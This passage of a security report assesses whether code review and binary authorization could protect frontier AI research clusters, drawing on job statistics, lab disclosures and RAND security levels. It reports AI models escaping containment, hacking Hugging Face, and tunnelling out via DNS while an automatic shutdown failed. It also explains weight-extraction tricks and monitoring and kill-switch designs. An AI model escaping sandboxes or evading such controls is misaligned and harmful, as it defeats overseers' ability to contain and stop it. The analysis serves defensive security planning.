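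A few long jobs use most of the computing power. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, studied a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that served a single project adapting language models to medicine. Most jobs finished within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of jobs on 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week. On one of the Shanghai clusters, initial model training accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time, while evaluations accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time.

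Reviewing only the few large jobs would protect the most expensive computing time but not the weights, because an evaluation has to load the model it tests. A job that uses one GPU for two minutes may have the same access to a finished model as the job that trained it for weeks.

### Why an experiment is harder to review than a service

The mail team in the earlier examples might review a fix once and run the result for weeks, but a researcher may use a piece of code for one afternoon, find that the idea doesn't work and delete it. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests how little of this code survives. The company made four notable changes to the design and training method between one model and the next, and chose each through a series of small test runs. Reviewing every test would mean reading a lot of code that would soon be discarded.

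Settings are a bigger obstacle to review than code. BAB's default policy requires review of configuration, which works for a mail server because its settings rarely change. In machine learning, a change of settings is often the whole experiment. To choose a learning rate, which controls how strongly a model responds to each batch of data, Poolside trained small models of four sizes with six learning rates and five amounts of data. A full grid of those values has 120 combinations, all of which could run the same code. A reviewer could check that the numbers weren't absurd, but couldn't tell which was right, because the experiment was meant to find that out.

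Researchers don't even decide in advance how long a run will last. In the Japanese project, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that people usually set a generous time limit, watch the results and stop the job once the model has trained enough or isn't making progress.

A good argument for reviewing experiments anyway is that they can become important very quickly. Kant told Latent Space that Poolside's large training runs include changes whose experimental results came in only the day before the run started. A company could review code only when it enters such a run. This would catch sabotage aimed at the final model and give reviewers far less to read, but experiments would still run unreviewed with whatever access they had.

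### How many reviewers would it take?

Meta's two clusters together received 11,600 jobs a day, or 81,200 a week. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 6,770 hours a week, or 169 people working 40 hours each. At 15 minutes per job, it would take 508 people. Few people could read code attentively for 40 hours a week, and at 20 hours each, Meta would need twice as many reviewers.

Some of those jobs wouldn't need a fresh review. Meta's system automatically restarts a job when a hardware check ends it, and Kokolis and colleagues describe one large job that restarted 35 times. Skipping review for restarts wouldn't lower the total much, because only 2% of jobs on the larger cluster ended by returning to the queue, and another 10% ended because a more urgent job displaced them. Failed programs would waste more of the reviewers' time. At 15 minutes a job, the larger cluster alone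 would need 315 reviewers, about 76 of whom would be reading programs that went on to fail.

The company would have much less to review if it checked each change to the code, rather than each job, and let researchers run the approved version as often as they like. It could also reduce the load by having a second person approve a launcher, a program that starts jobs only with approved code and with settings inside approved ranges. Researchers would then need another review only to change the launcher or go outside the ranges.

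| What people review | Assumption | Reviews per day | Reviewers at 5 minutes | Reviewers at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | None | 11,600 | 169 | 508 |
| Every code change | One change for every 10 jobs | 1,160 | 17 | 51 |
| The launcher and its ranges | One new approval for every 100 jobs | 116 | 2 | 5 |

Only the number of jobs comes from Meta. The ratios in the lower two rows are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With three jobs for each code change instead of ten, the company would need 56 reviewers at five minutes per review, or 169 at 15 minutes. The longer time is more realistic for a change to training code, which is harder to understand than a new number in a settings file.

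By the same arithmetic, Poolside would need 5 to 10 full-time reviewers for fewer than 70 researchers if reviewing each experiment took five minutes, and 14 to 29 if it took 15 minutes. It could need more if one experiment involves several jobs.

Poolside's existing method shows how a launcher could save so much work. In *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, Rowell and Kant explain that a researcher writes a short program that lists the values to try and generates a configuration for each. Poolside's system stores every configuration with the source code that generated it, and starts the runs. A large search can involve thousands of small experiments. Even for the grid of 120 learning-rate runs, reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 30 hours, while someone could review the generating program once in perhaps 15 minutes. Rowell and Kant don't mention a second person who approves these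 programs, so this review would be an addition to Poolside's method.

Evaluations suit a launcher particularly well because they run similar tests on one model after another. The Shanghai cluster where evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs ran only about 109 GPU jobs a day. If a reviewed launcher had run all the evaluations, about eight jobs a day would have been left for people to review, which would take two hours at 15 minutes each. This is a favourable case, because the institute's other cluster ran about 3,600 GPU jobs a day.

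A launcher helps only when the settings it accepts can't do much harm. A learning rate within an approved range could ruin a run but couldn't send the weights anywhere, while a setting that names the output folder could send them to the wrong place. Researchers testing a new training method also need new code, which approved ranges can't cover.

### The wait may matter more than the reading

A company with 24,000 GPUs could probably afford fifty reviewers, but the delay caused by review is harder to solve with money. *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google's own practice, used the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, which summarises the study, a review took about four hours on average, with small changes finished within one hour and larger ones within five. Reviews at other companies took more than 15 hours on average.

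A four-hour wait for code review is short for a service that will run for weeks. Suppose, though, that a researcher's experiments take ten minutes each, and she needs another ten minutes to study each result and change the code. She could complete 24 in an eight-hour day. If each change took four hours to approve, she would complete one and be partway through the second. She could work on several ideas in parallel, but each would advance by only one or two steps a day.

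Poolside's experience suggests that even much shorter delays affect researchers. The company replaced its cluster's scheduling software partly because the old software had begun taking tens of minutes to find machines for a job. Poolside reports that the new scheduler consistently takes less than a minute, and that this made the rest of its automation practical.

People also find ways around rules that slow them down. Microsoft (2025) warns that if every change to a shared repository must pass production-grade tests, the extra work could drive data scientists back to experimenting on their own machines or in separate environments. That warning is about automated tests, and waiting for a colleague's review usually takes longer. If researchers avoided review in the same way when working with valuable models, the company would lose both the review and its record of what they ran, and copies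 of the weights might end up in less protected places. An exemption with other controls could then be safer than a strict rule that people evade.

Google probably exempts machine learning experiments because there are so many jobs, the code is short-lived, and waiting for review would slow the work. These are strong reasons not to have a human read every experiment before it starts, but they don't justify running experiments without a trusted build or a record of their source, since a computer can handle both.

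### Keeping the source of unreviewed code

Google has described two mechanisms that could serve as alternative controls for machine learning. It hasn't connected either of them to the exemption, so it is an inference that they serve this purpose.

One option is a policy that requires only that code be auditable. Under such a policy, a researcher could run a training program from her own folder without a colleague's approval, as long as the central service had built it. Google would keep the source for at least 18 months. Google's retention rule explicitly covers unsubmitted code, which suggests that Google expects some of it to run. Iterative machine learning is a likely source of such code, but so is any service with a lenient policy.

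Storing the code is much easier than reading it. At Meta's rate, a cluster would run about 6.4 million jobs in 18 months. Keeping a separate 10-megabyte copy of the source for each job would take 64 terabytes, about 3% of the storage on the 800-GPU Japanese cluster. The build may be a greater burden than the storage, because a five-minute build would turn a two-minute experiment into a seven-minute one.

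As with the mailbox copier, such a record could help an investigation but wouldn't stop a theft. BAB's daily check would usually come too late as well, since half of the Shanghai jobs finished within two minutes.

Somebody also needs a reason to look at the record. Five people could review a random 1% of Meta's jobs afterwards, at 15 minutes per job, and nobody would have to wait. However, a thief who needed only one job would have a 99% chance of avoiding review, while someone who sabotaged 100 jobs over several weeks would have a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. Random checks are therefore better at catching a persistent saboteur than a thief, and a company worried about theft would do better to focus on jobs that read the weights.

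Eighteen months may also be too short a time to keep source code in AI development. If altered training code damages a model and the company uses that model to help train the next one, the company may not discover the harm until after the source code has been deleted. Longer retention is feasible. Kant says Poolside never overwrites its training data or old versions of its code, and could still repeat runs from two years ago.

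### Keeping experiments away from sensitive machines

The other mechanism is workload security rings, Google's name for the four classes of workload described earlier. Their connection with experiments is partly explicit. Google presents the rings as a way to limit the danger from workloads that must run without BAB. The rings also seem to protect Google from machine learning jobs exempt from human review, but this is an inference.

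An experiment with neither BAB nor a sandbox may run only on development machines, away from services that hold user data. Google acknowledges that such an experiment could still compromise other programs on those machines.

This protection would matter most for small experiments. A training run that fills whole servers doesn't share them with other jobs, but several jobs that each need one GPU can run on the same server. The rings deal only with jobs sharing a server, so they wouldn't stop an experiment from reading model weights on shared storage if its identity had permission.

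Separation also leaves more computing power idle, because one pool can't easily use another's spare machines. To move a machine between pools, Google has to clear all the work from it, restart it and put it through its most thorough check of the machine's built-in software. Google can give its most critical services their own machines without leaving much capacity idle because those services are small, but in model training the largest jobs on the cluster are among those that most need protection. Meta's clusters were already 83% and 85% busy, and Kokolis and colleagues write that any downtime caused excessive queues. If separate pools left another 5% of the 24,000 GPUs idle, Meta would lose the use of 1,200.

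An unreviewed experiment that reads valuable weights doesn't fit any of the four classes. If the weights count as sensitive data, the job needs BAB and a production machine, but a job with neither BAB nor a sandbox may run only on a development machine. Adding a sandbox alone wouldn't be enough, because the job could still misuse the weights. Google says it runs several isolated pools for sensitive and critical workloads, and that its public description simplifies them. One of these pools might hold machine learning research, with its own limits on what can leave, but Google hasn't said so.

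## What do frontier AI developers say they require of code on research clusters?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on who may access the weights of an unreleased model, but neither appears to have published a rule that a second person must approve an experiment's code before it runs. OpenAI has described that kind of approval only for the code that operates its clusters. Anthropic has named binary authorization among the measures it expected to adopt, but hasn't said whether its research clusters use it.

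### Review of the cluster's own code

OpenAI gave its fullest account of code on its research clusters in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). OpenAI wrote that it trained its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and managed the jobs with Kubernetes. The teams that maintained the clusters kept the clusters' settings as code and released changes through automated pipelines. Merging a change into the branch that the pipelines install "requires multi-party approval". The pipelines also enforced the expected settings every time the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day, so a setting changed by hand shouldn't have lasted long.

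For this infrastructure code, the rule resembles BAB's default policy. A researcher would have needed a colleague's approval to open a new route through the cluster's firewall, but OpenAI described no requirement that anyone else review changes to her training program.

When a researcher's job started, OpenAI used Kubernetes admission control to limit its container's privileges and network access. A job that asked for too much of either would presumably have failed this check, but OpenAI doesn't mention checking where the program came from, who had reviewed it or whether a trusted system had built it. Researchers could apparently run what they liked within the limits set by the reviewed infrastructure.

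OpenAI presented this as a snapshot that would change, so it is better read as a record of past practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, gives a newer list. The list covers encryption, access controls, staff screening, sandboxes and outside audits, but not code review or signed images. OpenAI calls it "non-exhaustive", so the omission is only weak evidence about what its clusters check.

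### Anthropic and trusted code

In July 2023, Anthropic called for something closer to Google's approach. Its post *Frontier Model Security* urged AI developers to adopt two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to critical systems and people must ask a colleague for time-limited access. It also recommended SLSA to establish where models and their software came from. These recommendations to the industry don't show what Anthropic itself had in place.

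Anthropic made a firmer commitment in 2024, when it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into levels. For AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic committed to securing the software used to develop its models so that "only trusted code and hardware is used". It expected the measures to include "binary authorization", software inventories and checks on the integrity of finished files. The term "binary authorization" is in lower case and probably refers to the general technique rather than to Google's system. Anthropic didn't specify whether binary authorization would apply to experiments or only to finished software.

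When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls and described a few of them, including "binary allowlisting", which lets a computer run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic reported this for endpoints, a term that usually means staff laptops and workstations. Such a list might block an unknown program on a researcher's laptop, but the researcher could still write a training script in an approved editor and send it to the cluster with an approved tool.

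Anthropic also mentioned "enhanced change management protocols". Change management usually involves recording and approving changes to important systems, so it may include a second person's review. But the company doesn't specify which changes the protocols cover, and such protocols more typically cover new releases of a cluster's software than a researcher's frequent code edits. Anthropic may also check code on its clusters under one of the many controls it didn't describe.

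Anthropic's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists "comprehensive records of critical AI development activities" among the company's objectives, which would help with the problem of short-lived code. If those records linked each training run to its exact source, they would serve much the same purpose as BAB's requirement for auditable code. But the policy presents them as an objective, not as an existing practice. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and these reports would be a natural place to describe progress on the records.

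### Two people to open the weights

The companies' rules on access to weights are much clearer than what they say about code. In 2024, OpenAI described AccessManager, an internal service that staff used to request access to sensitive resources. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. The company's May 2026 framework still includes multi-party approval for unreleased weights, together with detailed logs. Anthropic also reported two-party authorization for access to weights among its ASL-3 controls.

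These approvals cover a person's access, while BAB checks the program that will use that access. Suppose a researcher asks to read a new model's weights for a week to test its knowledge of chemistry. Her request is reasonable, and two colleagues approve it. If her access extends to any job she submits, she could run the chemistry test and then run a program that copies the weights. Her colleagues approved her stated purpose, but nobody checked that her code serves it.

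It is still a useful control because it reduces the number of people who could try this. An outsider who stole the account of a researcher without access would have to persuade someone to grant it. It also gives investigators a short list of suspects. But people who have access can still run unreviewed code, which Google built BAB to prevent.

Both companies also try to stop the weights from leaving, whatever program has read them. OpenAI's research network in 2024 blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations. Anthropic says its security measures include "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how quickly data can leave. A bandwidth limit works because weights are very large files. If a model took up two terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying it out would take more than two days, during which an alarm could go off. (Both numbers are invented, as Anthropic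 hasn't published its limit.) The limit does little to stop someone from stealing a short file that describes a new training method, and nothing to stop someone from damaging the model where it is.

The ASL-3 standard behind Anthropic's controls also has a narrower aim than BAB. Anthropic writes that the controls primarily target sophisticated non-state attackers. In May 2025, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to be able to stop employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The controls may still hinder these employees, who are in the best position to submit a malicious research job.

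### Exceptions for research

OpenAI has been about as vague on exceptions as Google is on its exemption for machine learning. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was sometimes vital to allow "exceptions with appropriate compensating controls" because researchers' needs change quickly. It didn't give an example, say who approved the exceptions or set a time limit for them.

The passage is about the security of research infrastructure in general. An exception might give a project access to an outside website or let its containers run with more privileges. OpenAI hadn't published any requirement to review experiments, so researchers wouldn't have needed an exception to run unreviewed code.

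OpenAI has since become more specific about exceptions for internet access. According to its technical report on a security incident in July 2026, high-risk jobs can't connect to the internet directly or indirectly, though some may use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research jobs may use that service, or have it fetch live pages, "only on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI's rule, like Google's, depends on the job's risk, but its exceptions concern what the job can reach rather than how its code was written.

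### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The incident happened during routine tests of cybersecurity skills, when OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says each test ran in its own container but installed software from a shared internal server, which many research jobs accessed with the same credential. The models exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier break-in to the server, but the models found another way through within days.

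When many unrelated jobs share a credential, the server's owners can't use it to give one job less access than another, as they could with service identities. Separate identities might have limited the damage, but a check on code at launch probably wouldn't have, because staff had started the tests legitimately and the models produced the harmful commands afterwards.

OpenAI responded to the incident by halting some of its research while it rebuilt the clusters' defences. It was also responding to early tests of Astra, a model then in development, which suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so OpenAI couldn't wait until Astra's release to meet the stricter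 standard.

| When | What OpenAI paused | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Running frontier models on research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | A check of each type of work individually |
| From early August | Internal work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements | A move to more secure environments |
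| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| On hold as of 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and more evidence that the model behaved as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Tested fixes for a second escape |

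In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The second row comes from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and most of the rest comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

In the August post, OpenAI also announced that any research job that executes "model-generated or otherwise untrusted code" must do so in a stronger sandbox. Software that a model's output could compromise must also run in one. The later technical report specifies that for high-risk work the sandbox must be a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the real one) with two separate layers of network restrictions around it.

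OpenAI's public description doesn't explain what makes code trusted, whereas BAB's default policy does. If OpenAI trusts a training script because an employee wrote it, a malicious employee's script could run outside the stronger sandbox while a harmless script written by a model ran inside it. If OpenAI treats every unreviewed script as untrusted, the rule covers a large share of research and is a strong alternative control.

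### What the changes cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a total figure. Four weeks after disclosing the incident, it still had a significant number of research jobs to move to the new environments, and was moving safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI's automated systems now examine what models do, along with the reasoning they write down, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems and then to staff. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

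OpenAI's spending shows that a leading developer will accept expensive security on its research clusters once it thinks the risk is high enough. The trusted build and stored copy of the source that BAB requires for each job would probably need much less computing power than that security does. But human review makes the researcher wait, while a monitoring system can read a model's output as the experiment runs, so OpenAI's spending is weaker evidence that researchers would accept a four-hour delay for each change.

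The monitoring also had limits. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it.

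### A central switch for research jobs

OpenAI has since described a system that resembles BAB more closely than anything else in its 2026 documents. *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that Control Room works through the systems that run the models, so it can stop a job even if the researcher's own program has no way to do so. Jobs need permission to keep receiving output, and there is a delay in stopping them because the systems store each permission for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models on the research clusters stop producing output.

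Under Control Room, as with Borg's certificates, a job needs something that only a central system can give it, so a researcher can't avoid the control by leaving it out of her code. But Borg checks a program before it runs, while Control Room, as OpenAI describes it, lets a job continue until somebody has a reason to stop it. Control Room's switch halts model output, so it might not affect a program that only copies a file of weights.

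OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how these controls fit together. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, a model passes through three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Frontier training runs without an internet connection, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a barrier around the whole cluster.

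OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards between stages. The company might examine a model's behaviour thoroughly before giving it to staff even if only one researcher had read the code that trained it. This review could reveal sabotage that made the model behave badly in tests, but it might miss a well-hidden change, and it would come too late to prevent a theft.

Two other measures are closer to an advance check. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply to a few large runs rather than thousands of experiments. The paper described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star". The other measure, Auto-Review, applies to staff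 who use OpenAI's coding agent. By default, a second model judges potentially dangerous actions before the agent takes them and refers them back to the user. Auto-Review checks actions one at a time and doesn't establish that a colleague has approved a program.

OpenAI's reports are more informative than a list of promises because some describe failures. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that OpenAI's own models, acting as attackers, found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Google hasn't published a test of this kind for BAB. However, the test covers only the isolation around an experiment, and a researcher who has permission to read the weights is already inside that isolation.

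### What Google says about its own models

Google already has BAB, but the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't specify which code a training job may run. To address the theft of weights, the framework recommends an overall security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach, using a scale from RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights. It recommends level 2 for the listed capabilities in biological weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate it.

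The link to the BAB paper in Curry and Beanish's guidance suggests that BAB covers at least part of Google's AI work, perhaps the services that run finished models. The link doesn't establish that Google reviews its training code before running it, given the exemption for iterative machine learning. No public Google document appears to state whether BAB checks the jobs that train Gemini, Google's main family of models.

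### What outside bodies ask for

RAND defines its levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those organisations |

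Level 3 is the first level that directly addresses BAB's main concern. RAND's most urgent recommendations include keeping weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the programs people use to access a model. A developer could make progress on all of these without reviewing experiments. But it would need some control over what a cluster job can do to be confident of stopping an insider whose job is allowed to read the weights, either by controlling the job's code or by strictly limiting the environment it runs in.

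The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to asking for approved software. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, it asks developers to explicitly authorise the software and people allowed to access unreleased weights, and to check those authorisations at least every six months. It also asks that a security team or automated tools review the security of the software interfaces that have this access.

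How much this requires depends on what counts as an interface. The program that lets staff send questions to an unreleased model certainly counts. If a researcher's evaluation script also counts because it opens the model's weights file, the Code calls for something like BAB on much of the research cluster, although automated review would be enough. Companies are likely to prefer the narrower meaning. The Code also lets them replace its listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives, so a company that runs every experiment in a sealed environment could argue that it doesn't need to approve each script.

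OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary for the Code, has an entry under almost the same heading. OpenAI writes that it limits interface access to "authorized personnel", reviews their access regularly and restricts how quickly they can extract information. The entry doesn't mention authorising software or reviewing its code. OpenAI may still do both, since the list is incomplete and the Code allows alternatives.

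In the US, NIST's 2024 supplement on developing generative AI securely also advises developers to include AI model code in their code review and analysis policies. It lets them decide which code a person must review and whether that review must happen before the code first runs. A company could follow the advice by reviewing training code when researchers merge it into the main repository, while letting them run their own versions before then.

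### What no developer discloses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published what share of their research jobs run code that a second person has approved. They also haven't said how many jobs run from images built by a trusted service, or whether their clusters would refuse a job without a valid build record. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company reviews nearly all its important training code out of habit, enforces review automatically, or leaves the choice to each team.

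None of the three companies says how many people can read the weights of its best unreleased model, how long approval usually lasts, or whether approval for a person extends to any program that person runs. They also don't report how many exceptions research projects have or how often those exceptions expire.

Developers can reasonably keep some security details secret. In 2024, OpenAI withheld details of how it detects intruders because an attacker could use them. Publishing a percentage would reveal much less. The most useful percentage would cover only jobs that can read or change the weights of an unreleased frontier model. It would be the share of those jobs that the cluster would have refused if nobody but the author had approved the code.

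## Which parts of the system would carry over to a frontier research cluster?

Most of BAB's mechanisms could work on a frontier research cluster. A lab could build its programs on a trusted service, give each job an identity, and make its data stores refuse jobs that fail a check. Requiring human review before every run would work poorly there, because experiments change so often and so many need the model weights.

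### Does a frontier lab have what Google had?

BAB relied on five features of Google's engineering: one code repository, one build system, service identities, a clear boundary around sensitive data, and long-running services.

A lab can easily keep its code in one repository, and some may already do so. Google explains that a single codebase gives it a single choke point for review. But research code contains valuable ideas, and a repository that every researcher can read makes those ideas easier to steal, even as it makes review easier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, recommends dividing a lab's technical knowledge into compartments, so that employees see only what their own work requires. The lab could keep one review system and restrict who may read each folder, but fewer people would then be qualified to review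 each change.

A lab could also require a single build path without using Borg, since Block added a check on builds to ordinary Kubernetes clusters. The lab would have to stop researchers from running scripts directly from shared folders and require each job's code to be packaged in an image. The build service could prepare the large, slow-changing libraries in advance and add only the researcher's own files each time. Those libraries are a weak point. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software.

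Service identities would take more work. On a typical Slurm cluster a job has the same access as the person who submitted it, and the approvals that OpenAI and Anthropic describe also give access to people. A lab would have to move that access from researchers to jobs. RAND's level 3 already includes a similar rule, under which even authorised users may read the weights only through approved software.

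The line around sensitive data can be clear for weights, because they are files. At RAND's level 3, a developer keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies. Checks on jobs can't contain ideas, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that ideas exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. Their report accepts that a lab might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its ideas, and a system like BAB would suit that choice.

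Experiments are inherently short-lived, unlike a mail service, but every research cluster also runs long-lived code, including the main training program, the software that loads the weights, and the tools that start other jobs. A lab could review that code much as Google reviews its services.

### The arguments for and against

Spradlin and colleagues define a build as any transformation of input files into output files. By that definition, a training run is a build that takes code and data as inputs and outputs weights. An evaluation is a test, and they treat a test as a build whose output is a result such as "pass". Anthropic made the same comparison in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), calling producing and deploying a model "almost identical" to building and deploying software. Anthropic added that even young labs without a large company's resources could put critical systems under the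 control of two people.

BAB attaches its policies to identities, so a lab could set stricter policies for identities that can access the weights and leave other research alone. Where review isn't practical, requiring auditable code still gives investigators a record of what ran.

The case for checking programs is stronger with senior staff, because colleagues may defer to the head of research or to an outsider using the head's password. A computer that checks the program applies the same rules to both of them as to a new intern. This is the practical benefit of the move from job identity to code identity that Google described when it announced BAB.

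Google's exemption for experiments without sensitive data would carry over at most in part, because model weights are sensitive. It might cover early tests of training methods on small models, but it would exclude much of a lab's most important research, including every evaluation of its newest model.

Experiments and controlled releases also have conflicting purposes. Spradlin and colleagues accept that a person may start an automated build or deployment, but write that the person shouldn't be able to influence what it does "in any meaningful way". Researchers want that influence over their jobs, and usually want to change a job again within hours.

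Delay is expensive when labs are racing one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab whose research ran one month behind a rival's would need about 9% more computing power to match its results, which would add $90 million if the rival's training run cost $1 billion. Reviewing every experiment might delay research by more or less than a month, since researchers can do other work while they wait. The experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that the strictest measures would improve security and cost a lot, but they disagreed about whether the improvement was worth the cost.

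These objections are much stronger against human review of each experiment than against trusted builds, stored source code and job identities. They hardly apply to the main training run, because a few hours of review add little to weeks of training.

### Four identities at an invented lab

Suppose a lab has a frontier model with two terabytes of weights, and its researchers start about 1,000 jobs a day. Every job runs under one of four identities, and the cluster refuses any job that doesn't meet that identity's policy. This example is invented, and no developer has published this design.

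| Identity | Access | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| small-experiments | Small models and their data, but no frontier weights | Code must be auditable. Nobody has to review it |
| weights-experiments | May read frontier weights, inside a sealed part of the cluster | Code and settings must be auditable. Results leave only through a logged channel with a strict size limit |
| main-training | May read and change the official frontier weights | A second person must approve code and settings. An emergency override also needs a second person |
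| weights-export | May copy weights out of the sealed area | A second person must approve code and settings, and changes wait 24 hours. Several people approve each copy. There is no override |

BAB would supply only the rules on code and settings. The network would have to enforce the size limit, and the export service would have to collect the approvals for each copy. Those approvals follow RAND's level 3, which requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. The 24-hour wait comes from level 4, where RAND proposes it for changes to the software that gives access to weights. The wait gives more people time to notice a malicious change, even if an attacker has taken over two accounts overnight.

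Experiments may read the official weights but not overwrite them, so a saboteur can't use an experiment to damage the model everyone else relies on. Any file written by a job that has read the weights must stay in the sealed area, since it could be a disguised copy of them.

A day at the lab might include these jobs:

| Time | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A software fault stops the main training run, and the engineer on call writes a fix | A second engineer approves the override, the run resumes, and the security team receives a notice |
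| 09:15 | A researcher tries a new training method on a small model, using code from her own folder | The trusted service builds the program and stores the source, and the job starts without review |
| 09:50 | She points the same program at the frontier weights | The job starts, but the weight store refuses its request because small-experiments isn't on the list |
| 11:00 | A colleague runs the latest version of an experiment on the frontier weights | The job runs in the sealed area and returns 9 kilobytes of results |
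| 13:30 | An evaluation tries to send a 40-gigabyte file out of the sealed area | The channel blocks the file and alerts the security team |
| 14:20 | A hardware fault interrupts the main run | The cluster restarts the run without review, because the code and settings match the approved version |
| 15:00 | The head of research changes the mixture of data in the main run | The cluster refuses the new settings until a colleague approves them |
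| 17:00 | The operations team copies the weights to a second data centre | Three people, one of them an executive, approve the copy, and the export service makes it |
| 23:40 | Someone with the head of research's password submits an altered export program | The cluster refuses the program because nobody else has approved it |

People had to approve three actions across about 1,000 jobs. The researcher may well have had an innocent reason for creating the file that was blocked at 13:30, such as saving the model's internal activity for later study. He could keep and analyse the file inside the sealed area.

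The new training method from 09:15 needs a reviewer only if the lab adopts it, because the code then has to enter the official repository before main-training will accept it. Labs sometimes add a promising change to a large run within a day, so reviewers would have to be available at short notice.

About 400 of the day's jobs ran as weights-experiments. These jobs are the main weakness in the design because they give unreviewed code access to the lab's most valuable files.

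### An experiment that changes every hour

One of those jobs belongs to a researcher who wants to know which parts of the frontier model become active when it reads a false statement. Running her program, studying the result and changing the code takes about an hour, and she would like to do this eight times a day. She needs to see the numbers inside the model, which a chat interface doesn't show. Suppose that she, or someone using her account, adds a few lines that copy the weights.

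**Requiring submission.** BAB's default policy would require a colleague to approve each version. The colleague would probably notice lines that plainly copy a file, and might also catch an honest mistake that would spoil the experiment.

A careful thief would avoid copying the file so openly. RAND warns that a function that returns a single weight can be enough, because a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. An engineer can also extract weights through a program that accepts any loss function, the formula used to score a model's output. The purpose of this experiment is to look inside the model, so the reviewer would have to distinguish suspicious access from ordinary access. Someone who approves several versions a day is unlikely to do that reliably.

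Waiting for review would cut the researcher's output from eight versions a day to four if each review took an hour, and to one at Google's average of four hours.

**Requiring auditable code and limiting output.** The researcher could instead run any code she liked, as long as the trusted service had built it and kept the source. The job would run in the sealed area and could send out only a small amount of data. RAND lists this among the acceptable ways to give researchers access at level 3, and suggests limiting total yearly output to less than 1% of the size of the weights.

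For the invented lab, 1% of two terabytes is 20 gigabytes a year. RAND advises assuming that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, since a thief could copy the weights at lower precision or take only part of the model. That reduces the limit to 2 gigabytes a year, or about 5.5 megabytes a day. Divided among 400 experiments, that is about 14 kilobytes each, which is enough for a few pages of text or a table of about 2,000 numbers, but too little for many charts.

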